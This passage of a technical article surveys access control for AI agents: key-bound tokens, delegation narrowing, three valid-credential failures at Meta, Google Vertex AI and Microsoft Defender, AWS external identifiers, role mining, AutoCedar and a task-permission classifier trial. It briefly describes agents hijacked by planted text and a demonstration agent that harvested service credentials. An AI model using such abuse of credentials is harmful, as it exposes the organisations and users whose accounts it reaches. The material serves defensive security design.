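3. For each request to the finance system, the host signs a new proof containing the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The finance system checks that the proof is recent and that its key matches the one in the token.

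DPoP protects against token theft. It also adds a second defence in the calendar example, because the compromised calendar service never receives the private key. Mutual TLS is an alternative that provides the same protection through the encrypted connection between host and service. South recommends that agents making high-value payments use interfaces that follow FAPI, a security profile for financial services that requires either DPoP or mutual TLS.

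With key-bound tokens, the payment agent can't use the orchestrator's token without the orchestrator's key. It has to get its own token, and the server can narrow the permissions during that exchange.

None of this helps when untrusted text steers an agent that has a valid token and the right key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that correctly validating the token confirms only that the agent holds the required scopes.

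### Which benefits of capabilities return

Plain token exchange recovers little of what capabilities offer. Structured details and narrowing at each step recover considerably more.

| Benefit | RFC 8693 alone | With structured details and narrowing at each step |
|---|---|---|
| No ambient authority | Only if the service ignores permissions outside the token and the host chooses a token for each task | The same |
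| Designation joined to authority | No, because a scope can cover any payee | Mostly, because the token fixes the payee and amount |
| Narrowing on delegation | Possible but not required | Required |
| Fine-grained subjects | Possible, if each run gets its own token | Possible, and each run can have its own key |
| Revocation | Not automatic for tokens already exchanged | Still difficult, especially for tokens narrowed offline |

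Niyikiza intends the last token in a chain to work as a capability. Whoever delegates the task fixes both the resource and the right to use it, and the agent acts on that token rather than its own permissions. The benefit disappears if the finance system also considers the agent's standing role, because a payment that the token forbids could then succeed under the role. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another draft, goes further by keeping the underlying OAuth tokens away from the agent and giving it only tokens for specific operations and resources.

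How precisely a token identifies the acting agent depends on what its "act" claim contains. McGuinness warns that several agents may share one registration with the authorization server, so a server that infers the actor from the registration can't tell them apart. Even if the claim correctly names the payment agent, that name may refer to every run of it. Issuing a separate token for each task keeps the permissions separate, but if two runs use the same name and don't record the task, the log won't show which of them made the payment.

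Revocation is the largest remaining gap. With a capability forwarder, Maria could cut off the orchestrator and every agent that had received access through it. If she cancels the orchestrator's token instead, the payment agent's token may still work. South calls this problem largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow offline, since no central service has to keep a record of them. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework can notify services when access ends, but they have to receive the notice and act on it.

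South also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. For invoice 4417 the limit would be one, which would prevent a double payment and limit the damage from a late cancellation. As with Santos-Grueiro's reservations, the finance system would have to use up the token as it makes the payment. It would also have to apply the limit to the whole task, because an agent that obtained a second token for invoice 4417 could pay Larch again.

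## Three security failures involving valid credentials

A delegation token identifies Maria to the finance system, but it protects the company only if that system checks what Maria may do. Failures at Microsoft in 2024 and at Google and Meta in 2026 all involved software whose valid credentials passed the checks in place. Google's platform gave agents permissions they didn't need, while Meta's and Microsoft's software needed its permissions but could use them on behalf of the wrong party.

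Only the Meta failure had known victims. Researchers found the other two flaws and reported them to the vendors. Reports like these show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often.

### Password resets for the wrong people

Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in the company's account recovery tool, which let users who couldn't log in to Instagram request a password reset link by email. A separate part of the system should have checked that the address they gave was the one registered to the account, but a bug prevented this. The system therefore sent links to strangers, who could set a new password and log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

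The tool had permission to start a reset for any account, which it needed because any user can get locked out. The attackers had no rights over the accounts they named, but the tool's requests went through because it was allowed to make them and nothing reliably verified that the person asking owned the account.

A filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. The true number is probably lower, since Meta said in the Nebraska letter that its count there might include owners who had reset their own passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and that of a senior US Space Force official. The intruders could also have read private messages, but Meta does not know whether they did.

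Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing account recovery on its other platforms.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* mainly recommends that software check that the person making a request owns the account, using their login session instead of anything they type in the chat. Its argument that a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email is less convincing, because people fall for such requests too, as a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security pointed out.

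People use account recovery because they can't log in, so they have no session to check. Meta's planned fix avoids this problem by comparing the address with the account's records, much as a payment rule compares an account number with Larch's supplier record. An attacker can still ask for a link, but only the owner will receive it. Someone who has also lost access to the registered email will need another way to prove ownership. Stack Overflow suggests putting account recovery behind human approval or a fixed rule.

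### An agent that could read every stored file

Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine runs AI agents for Google Cloud customers. By default, these agents worked through a "service agent", an account that Google manages so that its services can access resources. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Double Agents* that this account had far more permission than an agent needed.

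The researchers deployed an agent that collected the account's credentials. With these they could read everything in the project's file storage and download software images from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts couldn't open. Google's systems accepted the requests because the credentials were valid and the account had the necessary permissions.

The credentials' scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. But each request also needed a matching permission, which Google did not grant by default, so the scopes alone did not give the agent access to anyone's email.

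This was a demonstration in a controlled environment. A real attacker would first have needed to take over a company's agent or persuade the company to deploy a malicious one, perhaps disguised as a free productivity tool. The attacker could then have stolen all the project's stored files. Google told Unit 42 that other controls would have stopped anyone from using the account to alter the software images that customers rely on.

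Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect agents, so it benefits from publicizing such risks. But a second company had found a related problem. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reported in January that default settings on Vertex AI let users with few privileges obtain a service agent's privileges.

Google revised its documentation and deployment process, and advised customers to replace the default account with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes another option, in which each agent gets its own identity. The agent starts with access to the model and to its own logs, sessions and memories, and an administrator has to grant any further access. Developers must request this identity when they create the agent.

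The new identity's tokens also work only from the agent's own runtime environment. Like DPoP, this restriction protects against token theft but not against a malicious agent that holds the token legitimately, so the narrower permissions matter more against an agent like Unit 42's.

### A security scanner with many customers

Microsoft Defender for Cloud looks for security weaknesses in companies' cloud accounts, including those on AWS. Evans (2024) points out in *Critical Vulnerability Spotted in Microsoft Defender* that such a scanner needs to read nearly every service. To connect an AWS account, a customer runs a template that creates a role in the account for Defender to use.

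Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, who teach at the security training organization SANS, discovered a flaw in a template in Microsoft's public code repository. *Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (BrandonE, 2024), a database entry contributed by one of the finders, explains that few customers had used the template. For those who had, Defender could in limited circumstances disclose its findings about their AWS accounts to unauthorized third parties. Such findings would show an attacker which weaknesses a company had not yet fixed.

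*Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* (Evans, 2024) compares the flaw to a standard example in AWS's documentation, in which one customer of a service gives the service the name of another customer's role. The service is authorized to use that role, but there is no check on which customer it is acting for. Defender's permissions were not the problem, because it was supposed to have access to these accounts.

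Evans and Johnson reported the flaw on 7 February 2024. A month later, Microsoft rated it critical and paid them a bounty. According to the database entry, the vulnerable period ended on 7 March and customers don't need to take any action. The entry doesn't describe the fix, and its field for known attacks is blank, which is not evidence that there were none.

Microsoft's *Authentication architecture for AWS connectors* describes how Defender now connects to AWS. AWS checks that Microsoft signed the token and that the request comes from the expected application, then issues short-lived credentials. The application belongs to Microsoft, so these checks confirm that the request comes from Defender but don't identify the customer. Microsoft therefore also relies on conditions in each role that restrict which Microsoft identities may use the role.

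### How AWS ties a request to a customer

AWS's usual protection for such cases is the external identifier, a value that a vendor must send when it uses a customer's role. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS' AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes it as a way for the vendor to show whom it is acting for.

Suppose Maria's company hires a vendor whose agent reads invoices stored on AWS, and the vendor has many other customers. Using the numbers in AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, the protection works as follows:

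1. The vendor assigns the identifier 12345 to Maria's company and 67890 to another customer.
2. Maria's company creates a role for the vendor. The role's trust policy, which states who may use the role, requires both the vendor's AWS account and the identifier 12345.
3. When the vendor works for Maria's company, it names the role and sends 12345. AWS issues temporary credentials.
4. The other customer signs in to the vendor's service and enters the name of Maria's company's role. The vendor sends 67890 because that customer made the request, and AWS refuses.

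Without the identifier, step 4 would succeed, because role names aren't secret and the vendor's AWS account is trusted. The vendor must choose the identifier itself, because if customers could enter their own, the other customer could enter 12345.

AWS doesn't treat the identifier as a secret, and anyone who can view the role can see it. That is safe as long as the vendor always sends the identifier of the customer who made the request. *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, by the security testing company Praetorian, recommends protecting the identifier like a private key anyway, because vendors make mistakes. The identifier doesn't protect customers if an attacker takes over the vendor's whole system, since the attacker can then send any customer's identifier.

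The external identifier resembles the "switch hats" call at Tymshare, which a program used to state whose authority it was using. Naming a role still doesn't prove a right to it, so the vendor has to add the correct customer's identifier every time. Praetorian describes an alternative in which each customer gives the vendor a key to its own account. This is closer to a capability, because the other customer couldn't supply a key belonging to Maria's company. But the vendor then has to store all those keys, and an attacker could steal them.

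AWS has similar protections for its own services. A company that lets AWS's logging service write to its file storage can require the service to be acting for the company's own account. Otherwise, a stranger who knows the storage location's name could have the service write logs there.

Defender uses the AWS operation for outside login systems, which doesn't work with the external identifier. Evans explains that a role can instead check the session name or information in the identity token. To demonstrate this, he built a deliberately insecure scanner with two users, Alice and Eve. Eve could scan Alice's AWS account because the role checked only that the request came from the scanner. The scanner named each session after the logged-in user, so Alice could block Eve by requiring a session named after herself.

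### What would have stopped each failure

The table compares three controls: a one-hour permission, a task grant, and a check that the person asking is entitled to what they request.

| Failure | One-hour grant | Task grant | Check of the requester's own rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Only if it fixes the registered email address | Yes |
| Vertex AI | No | Yes, for anything outside the task | Partly |
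| Defender | No | Only if it is tied to the right customer | Yes |

A time limit would not have prevented any of the three failures. The attackers in the Meta case used the support tool while it was working normally, and a tool that serves users all day would need its permission all day. Unit 42's agent collected credentials every time someone called it, so it could have replaced any that expired. Evans's scanner already used temporary credentials, but Eve could still see Alice's files.

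Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* uses the Defender case to argue for a broker that gives agents narrow credentials for one action at a time, some lasting only 60 seconds. This would have helped with Vertex AI, where the agent had standing access to files it didn't need, but it would help much less with Defender. The broker considers the agent's identity and usual behaviour, the requested service and scope, and the risk. Unless it also checks which customer made the request, it could issue a narrow, one-minute credential for the wrong customer's account.

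Task grants have the same weakness whenever the requester defines the task. An attacker who asked Meta's tool to reset a celebrity's password would have received a grant to reset only that password. The grant would have prevented the attack only if it had also required the reset link to go to the address on file. In the Vertex AI case, even a permanent role would have prevented the failure if it had been limited to what the agent needed.

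Checking the requester's rights would have protected Google's private repositories, because customers had no right to open them, but not always the customer's own files. If an administrator with access to every file had called the malicious agent, the check would have passed for every file.

### How often vendors get the check wrong

Praetorian tested how 90 vendors handled the external identifier when connecting to customers' AWS accounts through roles. At 37% of the vendors, the website handled the identifier incorrectly, for example by letting customers choose or edit it. Another 15% had a correct website, but their servers accepted an altered identifier. These flaws affected 52% of the vendors in total, and the danger ranged from access to basic account information to control of the customer's data. Most of the vendors sold cloud security services. The tests are several years old, and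 some vendors have probably fixed their systems since.

Datadog (2024) reported a much lower figure. It found that 2% of the roles its customers had created for outside vendors failed to require an external identifier. The two results are compatible because they measure different sides of the connection. Maria's company could require 12345 and count as safe in Datadog's figures even if its vendor let other customers enter 12345.

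Neither figure is a rate of attacks, which would be hard to measure. Praetorian points out that an attacker can search for role names without leaving traces in the victim's logs, and customers would find it very hard to notice an intruder who comes in through the vendor.

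## Writing policies from activity logs, role mining and written requirements

A role limited to what the agent needed would have prevented the Vertex AI failure, but someone first has to work out what an agent needs. A company can look in logs of past activity, the permissions its staff already have, or written requirements. All three exist before anyone assigns a task, so a policy based on them is the same for every invoice. Zhou and Zhang put policy writing first among four parts of controlling an agent. The other three attach the policy's restrictions to identities, check actions against those restrictions and control where data goes, so a mistake in the policy affects them too.

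### From 90 days of activity to a policy

AWS records requests to its services in a log called CloudTrail. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that turns this log into a policy:

1. An administrator chooses a user or role and a period of up to 90 days.
2. The tool finds the services and actions that the role used in that period.
3. It lists them in a policy template, with placeholders for the resources.
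4. The administrator fills in the resources, adds or removes permissions, and replaces the broad policy with the new one.

A log entry records one event, such as a change to a particular database at 10:05. The template allows that kind of action at any time, and the administrator decides which resources it covers.

For some services, the tool identifies only that the role used the service, so the administrator has to pick the actions. It also doesn't identify individual "data events", such as reading a file in Amazon's storage service. If Larch's invoice is stored there, the template won't let the agent read it until someone adds that permission. The tool does count requests that AWS refused, so if hidden text made the agent attempt a forbidden action, that action could end up in the template. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists a limit of 100,000 log files and 25 gigabytes of data for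 each policy, so a busy account may have to use a shorter period.

Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares the permissions in a role with those its holder used in the last 90 days. In one example, a software account has a role with more than 3,000 permissions but has used only four, all for handling stored files. The tool recommends a role limited to file storage, and an administrator decides whether to apply the change.

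Google also uses machine learning to keep permissions that the holder hasn't used but will probably need. The model learns which permissions people tend to use together, which Google puts in the same ready-made role, and which are similar in meaning. This should preserve some permissions that are ordinary but rarely used. But to protect privacy, Google discards patterns that are uncommon across its customers. The general model is therefore unlikely to learn that one company's agent exports a ledger every January, although Google can adapt the model to a single organization.

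A short calculation shows how easily 90 days can miss a rare need. If a need arises at random, on average λ times a day, the chance that it doesn't arise in T days is

e^(−λT)

| Average frequency of the need | Chance that 90 days contain no example |
|---|---|
| Once every 30 days | 5% |
| Once every 90 days | 37% |
| Once a year | 78% |

If an agent needs each of ten permissions about once a year, a policy based only on 90 days of use would leave out about eight of them.

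A log-based policy can also grant too much, because it keeps any permission that an attacker made the agent use. Google's tool counts a permission as used even when a program only tests whether it has that permission. An attacker who takes over an agent and tests all 40 of its permissions would therefore make them all look necessary.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta object that such tools find excess permissions only after a company has granted them. By default, Google's tool waits 90 days before recommending anything, though a company can reduce this to 30 for some roles. An agent that gets a new identity for each run would never build up enough history. Google's tool also skips roles granted with a condition, such as an expiry date, so it can't help narrow temporary grants.

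Other tools use logs to produce attribute-based rules. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, combine a rule-finding algorithm with a language model that summarizes the rules in plain English for managers. They point out that logs reflect manual changes and undocumented old settings. The rules therefore describe how the company has been working, which may differ from what it intended. A readable summary gives managers a chance to notice the difference.

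### Rules learned from an agent's test runs

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, try to keep misuse out of the log by collecting it during a test phase, in which users give the agent only valid requests. Their system then builds a policy in two parts. The first is a graph of the order in which the agent called its tools. For the second, the system groups similar calls to each tool and generalizes each group. Numbers become ranges, and a language model helps turn text into patterns, such as any email address at the company. The system later allows a call if

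path ∈ G ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₖ)

where G is the set of permitted sequences and each R is the rule for one group of calls.

For the invoice agent, such a policy would block a change to Larch's bank details if no test run had included one. It would also block a second payment in the same run if the agent had never made more than one per run. A payment to the wrong account would probably pass, because the system would generalize the account numbers it had seen into a pattern that many other accounts also match.

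Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent, learning each policy from 60 valid requests. It caught 18 of 20 harmful or misleading requests. Some of these were easy to spot, such as a malformed email address or a year in the future, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform against a determined attacker.

The system also failed to complete 14 of 80 valid requests. It wrongly rejected eight of them, half because of unusually long inputs or processing times and the rest because they followed sequences that the test runs hadn't covered. The other six failed because the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and the policy blocked the resulting call.

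The learned patterns can be much broader than they look. The paper's example policy is supposed to limit a research agent to text files in two folders, with a further restriction in one of them. But the pattern, as printed, also includes a third option that matches any path without spaces, so it would accept a text file in a payroll folder. With only ten examples, the system produced patterns that accepted practically any input.

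Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that no test phase can cover every valid input. They suggest leaving out rare inputs in case some are abnormal, but this would also remove legitimate ones, because frequency alone can't distinguish a yearly audit from a single attack.

### Factoring a table of permissions into roles

Role mining starts from the permissions people hold, whether or not they use them. The aim is to find a set of roles that would give everyone the same access. Suppose four employees have five permissions between them:

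| | Read invoices | Create payments | Approve payments | Edit suppliers | Export ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maria | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jonas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Constrained Role Mining* (2012) defines the problem as factoring this matrix, called UPA, into a user-role matrix UA and a role-permission matrix PA:

UPA[i][j] = ⋁ₕ (UA[i][h] ∧ PA[h][j])

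User i has permission j if at least one role h belongs to the user and contains the permission. Three roles are enough here:

```
            UPA               UA            PA
Anna     1 1 0 0 0          1 0 0       1 1 0 0 0
Ben      1 1 0 1 1    =     1 1 0   ⊗   0 0 0 1 1
Maria    1 0 1 1 1          0 1 1       1 0 1 0 0
Jonas    1 0 1 0 0          0 0 1
```

The first role grants permission to read invoices and create payments, the second to edit suppliers and export the ledger, and the third to read invoices and approve payments. Ben has the first two roles, so his row combines the first two rows of PA.

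Anna's permission to create payments, Ben's to edit suppliers and Jonas's to approve payments must come from three different roles. If any two came from the same role, someone would gain a permission they don't have now. For example, a role that let Anna create payments and Jonas approve them would let each of them do both.

Finding the fewest roles means covering all the 1s in the matrix with as few blocks as possible, where a block is a group of users who all hold the same group of permissions. Tripunitara (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, explains that this problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every case, or even guarantee an answer within a factor of n^δ of the minimum, where n is the input size and δ is any number between 0 and 1.

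Real companies' data may still be manageable. Ene, Horne and colleagues solved practical cases in minutes by shrinking the matrix first. Their method sets aside an entry if any role that covers some other entry can be extended to cover it too. In the example, everyone who can create payments can also read invoices, so any role that lets Anna create payments can also let her read invoices. The algorithm doesn't have to handle her reading permission separately.

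When Tripunitara reran this method on ten of the older test cases, it removed every entry in seven and left at most 97 in the others. On 37 newer cases, it removed every entry in only three, so Tripunitara added a second step. This step lists every block that can't be made larger and has a solver choose the fewest that cover the matrix. It found the minimum for more than half of the newer cases. The others had too many blocks to list, so Tripunitara used a faster method that turns large blocks into roles but doesn't guarantee the fewest.

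The smallest set of roles may not make sense to the people who have to manage it. In the example, the second role combines supplier records with the ledger only because Ben and Maria both have those permissions. Suppose Maria kept the ledger permission from an earlier job in auditing. The algorithm has made her leftover permission part of a role, and the next person hired to maintain supplier records will receive it too. If the company removed Maria's ledger permission first, it would need at least four roles, so the uncorrected data looks better when judged only by the number of roles.

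Some role mining methods try to do more than keep the number of roles small. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) looks for the roles that probably produced the existing permissions, and adds business information about employees to make those roles easier to interpret. *Algorithms for Mining Meaningful Roles* also uses information about employees, but its experiments used artificial employee data because no real data was publicly available.

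Another approach lets the new roles differ from the old permissions. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) allows up to k differences and lets a company choose, for each user, whether the new roles may add permissions, remove them or both. Adding permissions may create a security risk, and removing them may stop someone from working. The algorithm can enforce these limits, but it can't identify Maria's ledger permission as the mistake.

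Even perfectly chosen roles would describe jobs rather than tasks, because the matrix records who has each permission but not which task it is for. The invoice agent is a single row with 40 ones, one for each permission it has. An exact factorization might divide these permissions among several roles, but the agent would receive all those roles and keep all 40. Using one row per task would require a record of what each task needed, and a "create payments" column would still allow payments to any payee.

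### AutoCedar: fixing the target first

Unlike logs and permission tables, written requirements can state what a company wants. A language model can translate them directly into Cedar rules, but the rules may look right and still allow something nobody approved. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by requiring agreement on a formal target before the model writes the policy.

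Suppose a company's requirements contain four sentences:

- Clerks may pay invoices of up to 500 euros.
- Managers may also pay invoices.
- No one may pay a supplier under investigation.
- All other payments are refused.

AutoCedar would process them as follows:

1. A language model proposes the vocabulary the rules will need, such as "clerk", "amount" and "under investigation".
2. It maps each sentence to the requests it affects. The word "also" has to mean that managers are a second group who may pay, not that a clerk must be a manager too. The third sentence restricts both groups.
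3. It writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar.
4. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves or rejects these pieces.
5. The software combines the approved pieces into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.

For payments, the floors would be

F₁ = clerk ∧ amount ≤ 500 ∧ ¬investigated
F₂ = manager ∧ ¬investigated

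and the finished policy must satisfy

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

where P is the set of payment requests the policy allows, L contains every request in a floor, and U contains the requests that every ceiling permits. The fourth sentence makes the list complete, so L and U are the same set. Without that sentence, AutoCedar would ask the reviewer whether the list was complete. If it wasn't, the only ceiling would be the ban on suppliers under investigation, and the policy could allow or refuse anything in between.

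The model then writes a policy, and Cedar's analysis tools check it against the target. If the policy left out the third sentence, the tools would return a counterexample, such as a manager paying a supplier under investigation. AutoCedar would pass this to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy, or to loosen it if the policy had refused something in a floor. In a run on the requirements for CyberChair, a conference management system, the first policy stopped reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews. The second passed all 79 checks. The target stays fixed, so the model can't pass by changing it. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

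Vatsa and colleagues tested the feedback on 100 tasks with ready-made targets. A model that saw the target but had only one attempt succeeded on 84. Repeated attempts with the verifier's ordinary messages raised this to 94, and AutoCedar's more specific instructions raised it to 100. AutoCedar succeeded on all 221 tasks in the full set with each of two models.

Vatsa and colleagues point out, however, that when AutoCedar builds its own target, joining the floors would be enough to give a policy that passes. The accuracy of the result then depends on the target.

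### Nineteen verified policies that were wrong

Vatsa and colleagues measured that accuracy by comparing AutoCedar's policies with reference policies in 200 cases. A policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar's policies were correct in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote policies directly. A language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most companies' documents.

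In a second test, Vatsa and colleagues turned requirements from three existing projects into 316 access requests. They checked whether each system's vocabulary could express a request, and whether its policy then made the right decision.

| Requirements | Requests | AutoCedar: expressed, then correct | Direct generation: expressed, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM course registration | 67 | 58, 58 | 47, 42 |
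| CyberChair | 41 | 31, 31 | 17, 16 |
| iTrust, a healthcare system | 208 | 181, 179 | 189, 51 |
| Total | 316 | 270, 268 | 253, 109 |

AutoCedar decided 85% of requests correctly and direct generation 34%, where requests that a system couldn't express counted as failures. Most of the gap comes from iTrust, where direct generation used broad categories that let it express more requests but lost the distinctions needed to decide them. The researchers translated the requests into each system's vocabulary by hand, which required some judgement.

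AutoCedar's failures in the 200 cases show the limits of verification. Three runs produced no policy. In the other 19 failures, the policy passed every check against its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required over-grants, meaning that the policy had to allow requests that the reference refused.

The verifier proves that the policy meets the target for every possible request, but not that the target is what the company wanted. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets band members download a new album. If the vocabulary has only a general "band member" role, members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake, so someone has to notice it during the review. The experiments didn't test how well people catch such mistakes.

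Omissions are another problem because AutoCedar checks only the actions that the requirements mention. The four sentences about payments, for example, don't mention supplier records. Cedar would refuse changes to those records by default, but if the model added a rule allowing those changes, no check against the target would reject it.

It is even harder to tell whether a policy is right when there is no separate reference to check it against. Mondl and colleagues also translate written rules into Cedar. Their software checks the policy for errors and contradictions, and a language model then judges whether it fits the text. They applied the policy to recorded runs of agents working with medical records. It blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy covers more of the 88 written rules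 than an earlier hand-coded version, which covered 23. But a policy that refused every change would also have blocked 100%, and they didn't measure how much legitimate work the agents could still do.

Even with the right target, requirements like these produce a standing policy. A clerk's agent could pay any invoice of up to 500 euros from any supplier not under investigation. The requirements can't limit the agent to paying Larch 480 euros, because the company wrote them before anyone requested payment of invoice 4417.

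## Predicting a task's permissions from its description

A company can instead wait until someone requests a payment, then work out the permissions from the wording of the request. In a trial published in September 2026, Noyan measured how well a small language model does this.

### Six hundred tasks at an invented company

The trial used a fictional company, TechCorp, with six departments and a written policy describing their work. A language model wrote 600 task requests based on the policy. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed, chosen from a list of 15. Each permission covers one kind of tool, such as reading a database, emailing someone outside the company or making a web request.

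Human reviewers checked 60 of the labelled tasks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* reports their agreement with the labels as 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That score was calculated after disagreements had been settled, so it probably overstates the initial agreement.

Noyan's system decides what to grant in three steps:

1. A role ceiling lists the permissions that the department can ever have.
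2. A classifier reads the task description and gives each of the 15 permissions a confidence score between 0 and 1. It selects those that score above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. The system grants only permissions that are both selected and under the role ceiling.
3. Three rules look for dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, and remove one permission from each pair they find.

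The classifier is RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters and is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100.

### How a wrong answer can score well

Before the rules for combinations apply, the system grants

G = R ∩ C

where R is the set of permissions in the role and C is the set the classifier selects. If N is the set the task needs, the over-grants are G \ N and the under-grants are N \ G.

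Some mistakes matter more than others, so Noyan gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. The 15 weights add up to 31. The trial's main measure is the share of this weight that a system removes, compared with granting everything:

removed = 1 − w(G) / w(A)

where A is the set of all the permissions and w adds up the weights in a set.

Suppose the invoice agent's company has only five permissions, with weights chosen for illustration. Maria asks the agent to pay invoice 4417.

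| Permission | Weight | Needed | In the role | Selected by the classifier | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create payments | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edit supplier records | 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Export ledger | 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read staff directory | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent can read the staff directory, which is a harmless over-grant, but it can't pay, which is a serious under-grant. The system removed 8 of the 11 units of weight, or 73%. A perfect answer would have granted the first two permissions and removed only 6 units, or 55%. The wrong answer scores higher because the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needs. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan therefore recommends reading the measure together with the share of tasks that have an under-grant.

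### Most of the weight removed, but 23% of tasks incomplete

On the 100 test tasks, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weight. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

Most companies already use roles, so a starting point of 15 permissions for every task is unusually permissive. Measured against the role ceiling instead, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the remaining weight, which supports Noyan's argument that roles leave agents with far more permission than a single task needs.

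However, 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The classifier alone caused this in 21% of the tasks. The role ceiling caused it in two more, because the labels for those tasks included permissions that their departments weren't supposed to have. At that rate, an agent that handled 60 tasks a day would fail or have to stop and ask for help on about 14 of them.

The 84.4% figure barely reflects these failures. It is high mostly because a typical task needs few of the 15 permissions. After both steps, an average of 4.85 units of weight remained, of which 0.53 were over-grants. The other 4.3 or so were correctly granted, so even a perfect system would have left at least that much and scored no higher than about 86%.

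Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system should be used to block agents in a real company only if fewer than 10% of tasks had an under-grant and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the share of grants that tasks needed, calculated for each permission and then averaged. Noyan also tested a larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, giving it six examples instead of training it on the tasks. The table shows the classifiers without the role ceiling.

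| Classifier and setting | Precision | Tasks with an under-grant | Average weight of over-grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, recommended thresholds | 0.915 | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, strictest thresholds | 0.941 | 27% | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended thresholds | 0.865 | 14% | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest thresholds | 0.697 | 10% | 2.88 |

No setting met both conditions. Noyan came closer by using a fixed list instead of the classifier to determine when a task could send external email. Precision rose to 0.940, but 18% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

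Noyan concludes that a better classifier would help less than a better list of permissions. The permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the weight of all over-grants. It covers both harmless and confidential data, so a classifier must grant access to both or neither. That breadth plausibly explains many over-grants, but the under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, and splitting one of them would not fix the rest.

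The trial also compared predictions with labels without running any agents. Zhou and Zhang note that different ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. An agent that can't look up a payment in the ledger might find the bank's confirmation in an email, so some of the 23% of tasks that were under-granted might have succeeded anyway. Other tasks might have failed even with every permission on the label. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of under-grants could plausibly be between about 16% and 32%. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle tasks from a new department.

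A company could start by running the classifier in Noyan's observe-only mode, which records requests that don't fit the task but lets them through. Granting too few permissions then interrupts nobody, but the system doesn't prevent misuse either.

### Forbidden combinations applied to whole roles

The three rules for dangerous combinations removed nothing from the recommended classifier's grants, because those grants never contained a forbidden pair. The rules are meant as a backstop, so Noyan also tested what they would do if an attacker bypassed the classifier and the agent received every permission in its department's role.

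In that case, the rules reduced the weight of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked legitimate tasks:

| Department | Tasks | Blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Security | 90 | 20 | 22% |
| Data and Analytics | 90 | 28 | 31% |

The other three departments had no forbidden pair in their roles, so they lost nothing.

The rules blocked so many tasks because a role contains permissions for many kinds of work. One rule removes web requests from any agent that can also read uploaded files, since such an agent could send a confidential file out of the company. Every department's role includes reading uploaded files, so the rule took web requests away from every agent in Data and Analytics. As a result, 28 tasks that needed to fetch something from the web failed, though none of them needed to read an uploaded file. Across the three departments,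 only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the pair that blocked it.

Noyan proposes leaving both permissions in place and blocking the second only after the agent has used the first. An analyst's agent could then fetch exchange rates as long as it hadn't opened an uploaded file. This should avoid nearly all the unnecessary blocking, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

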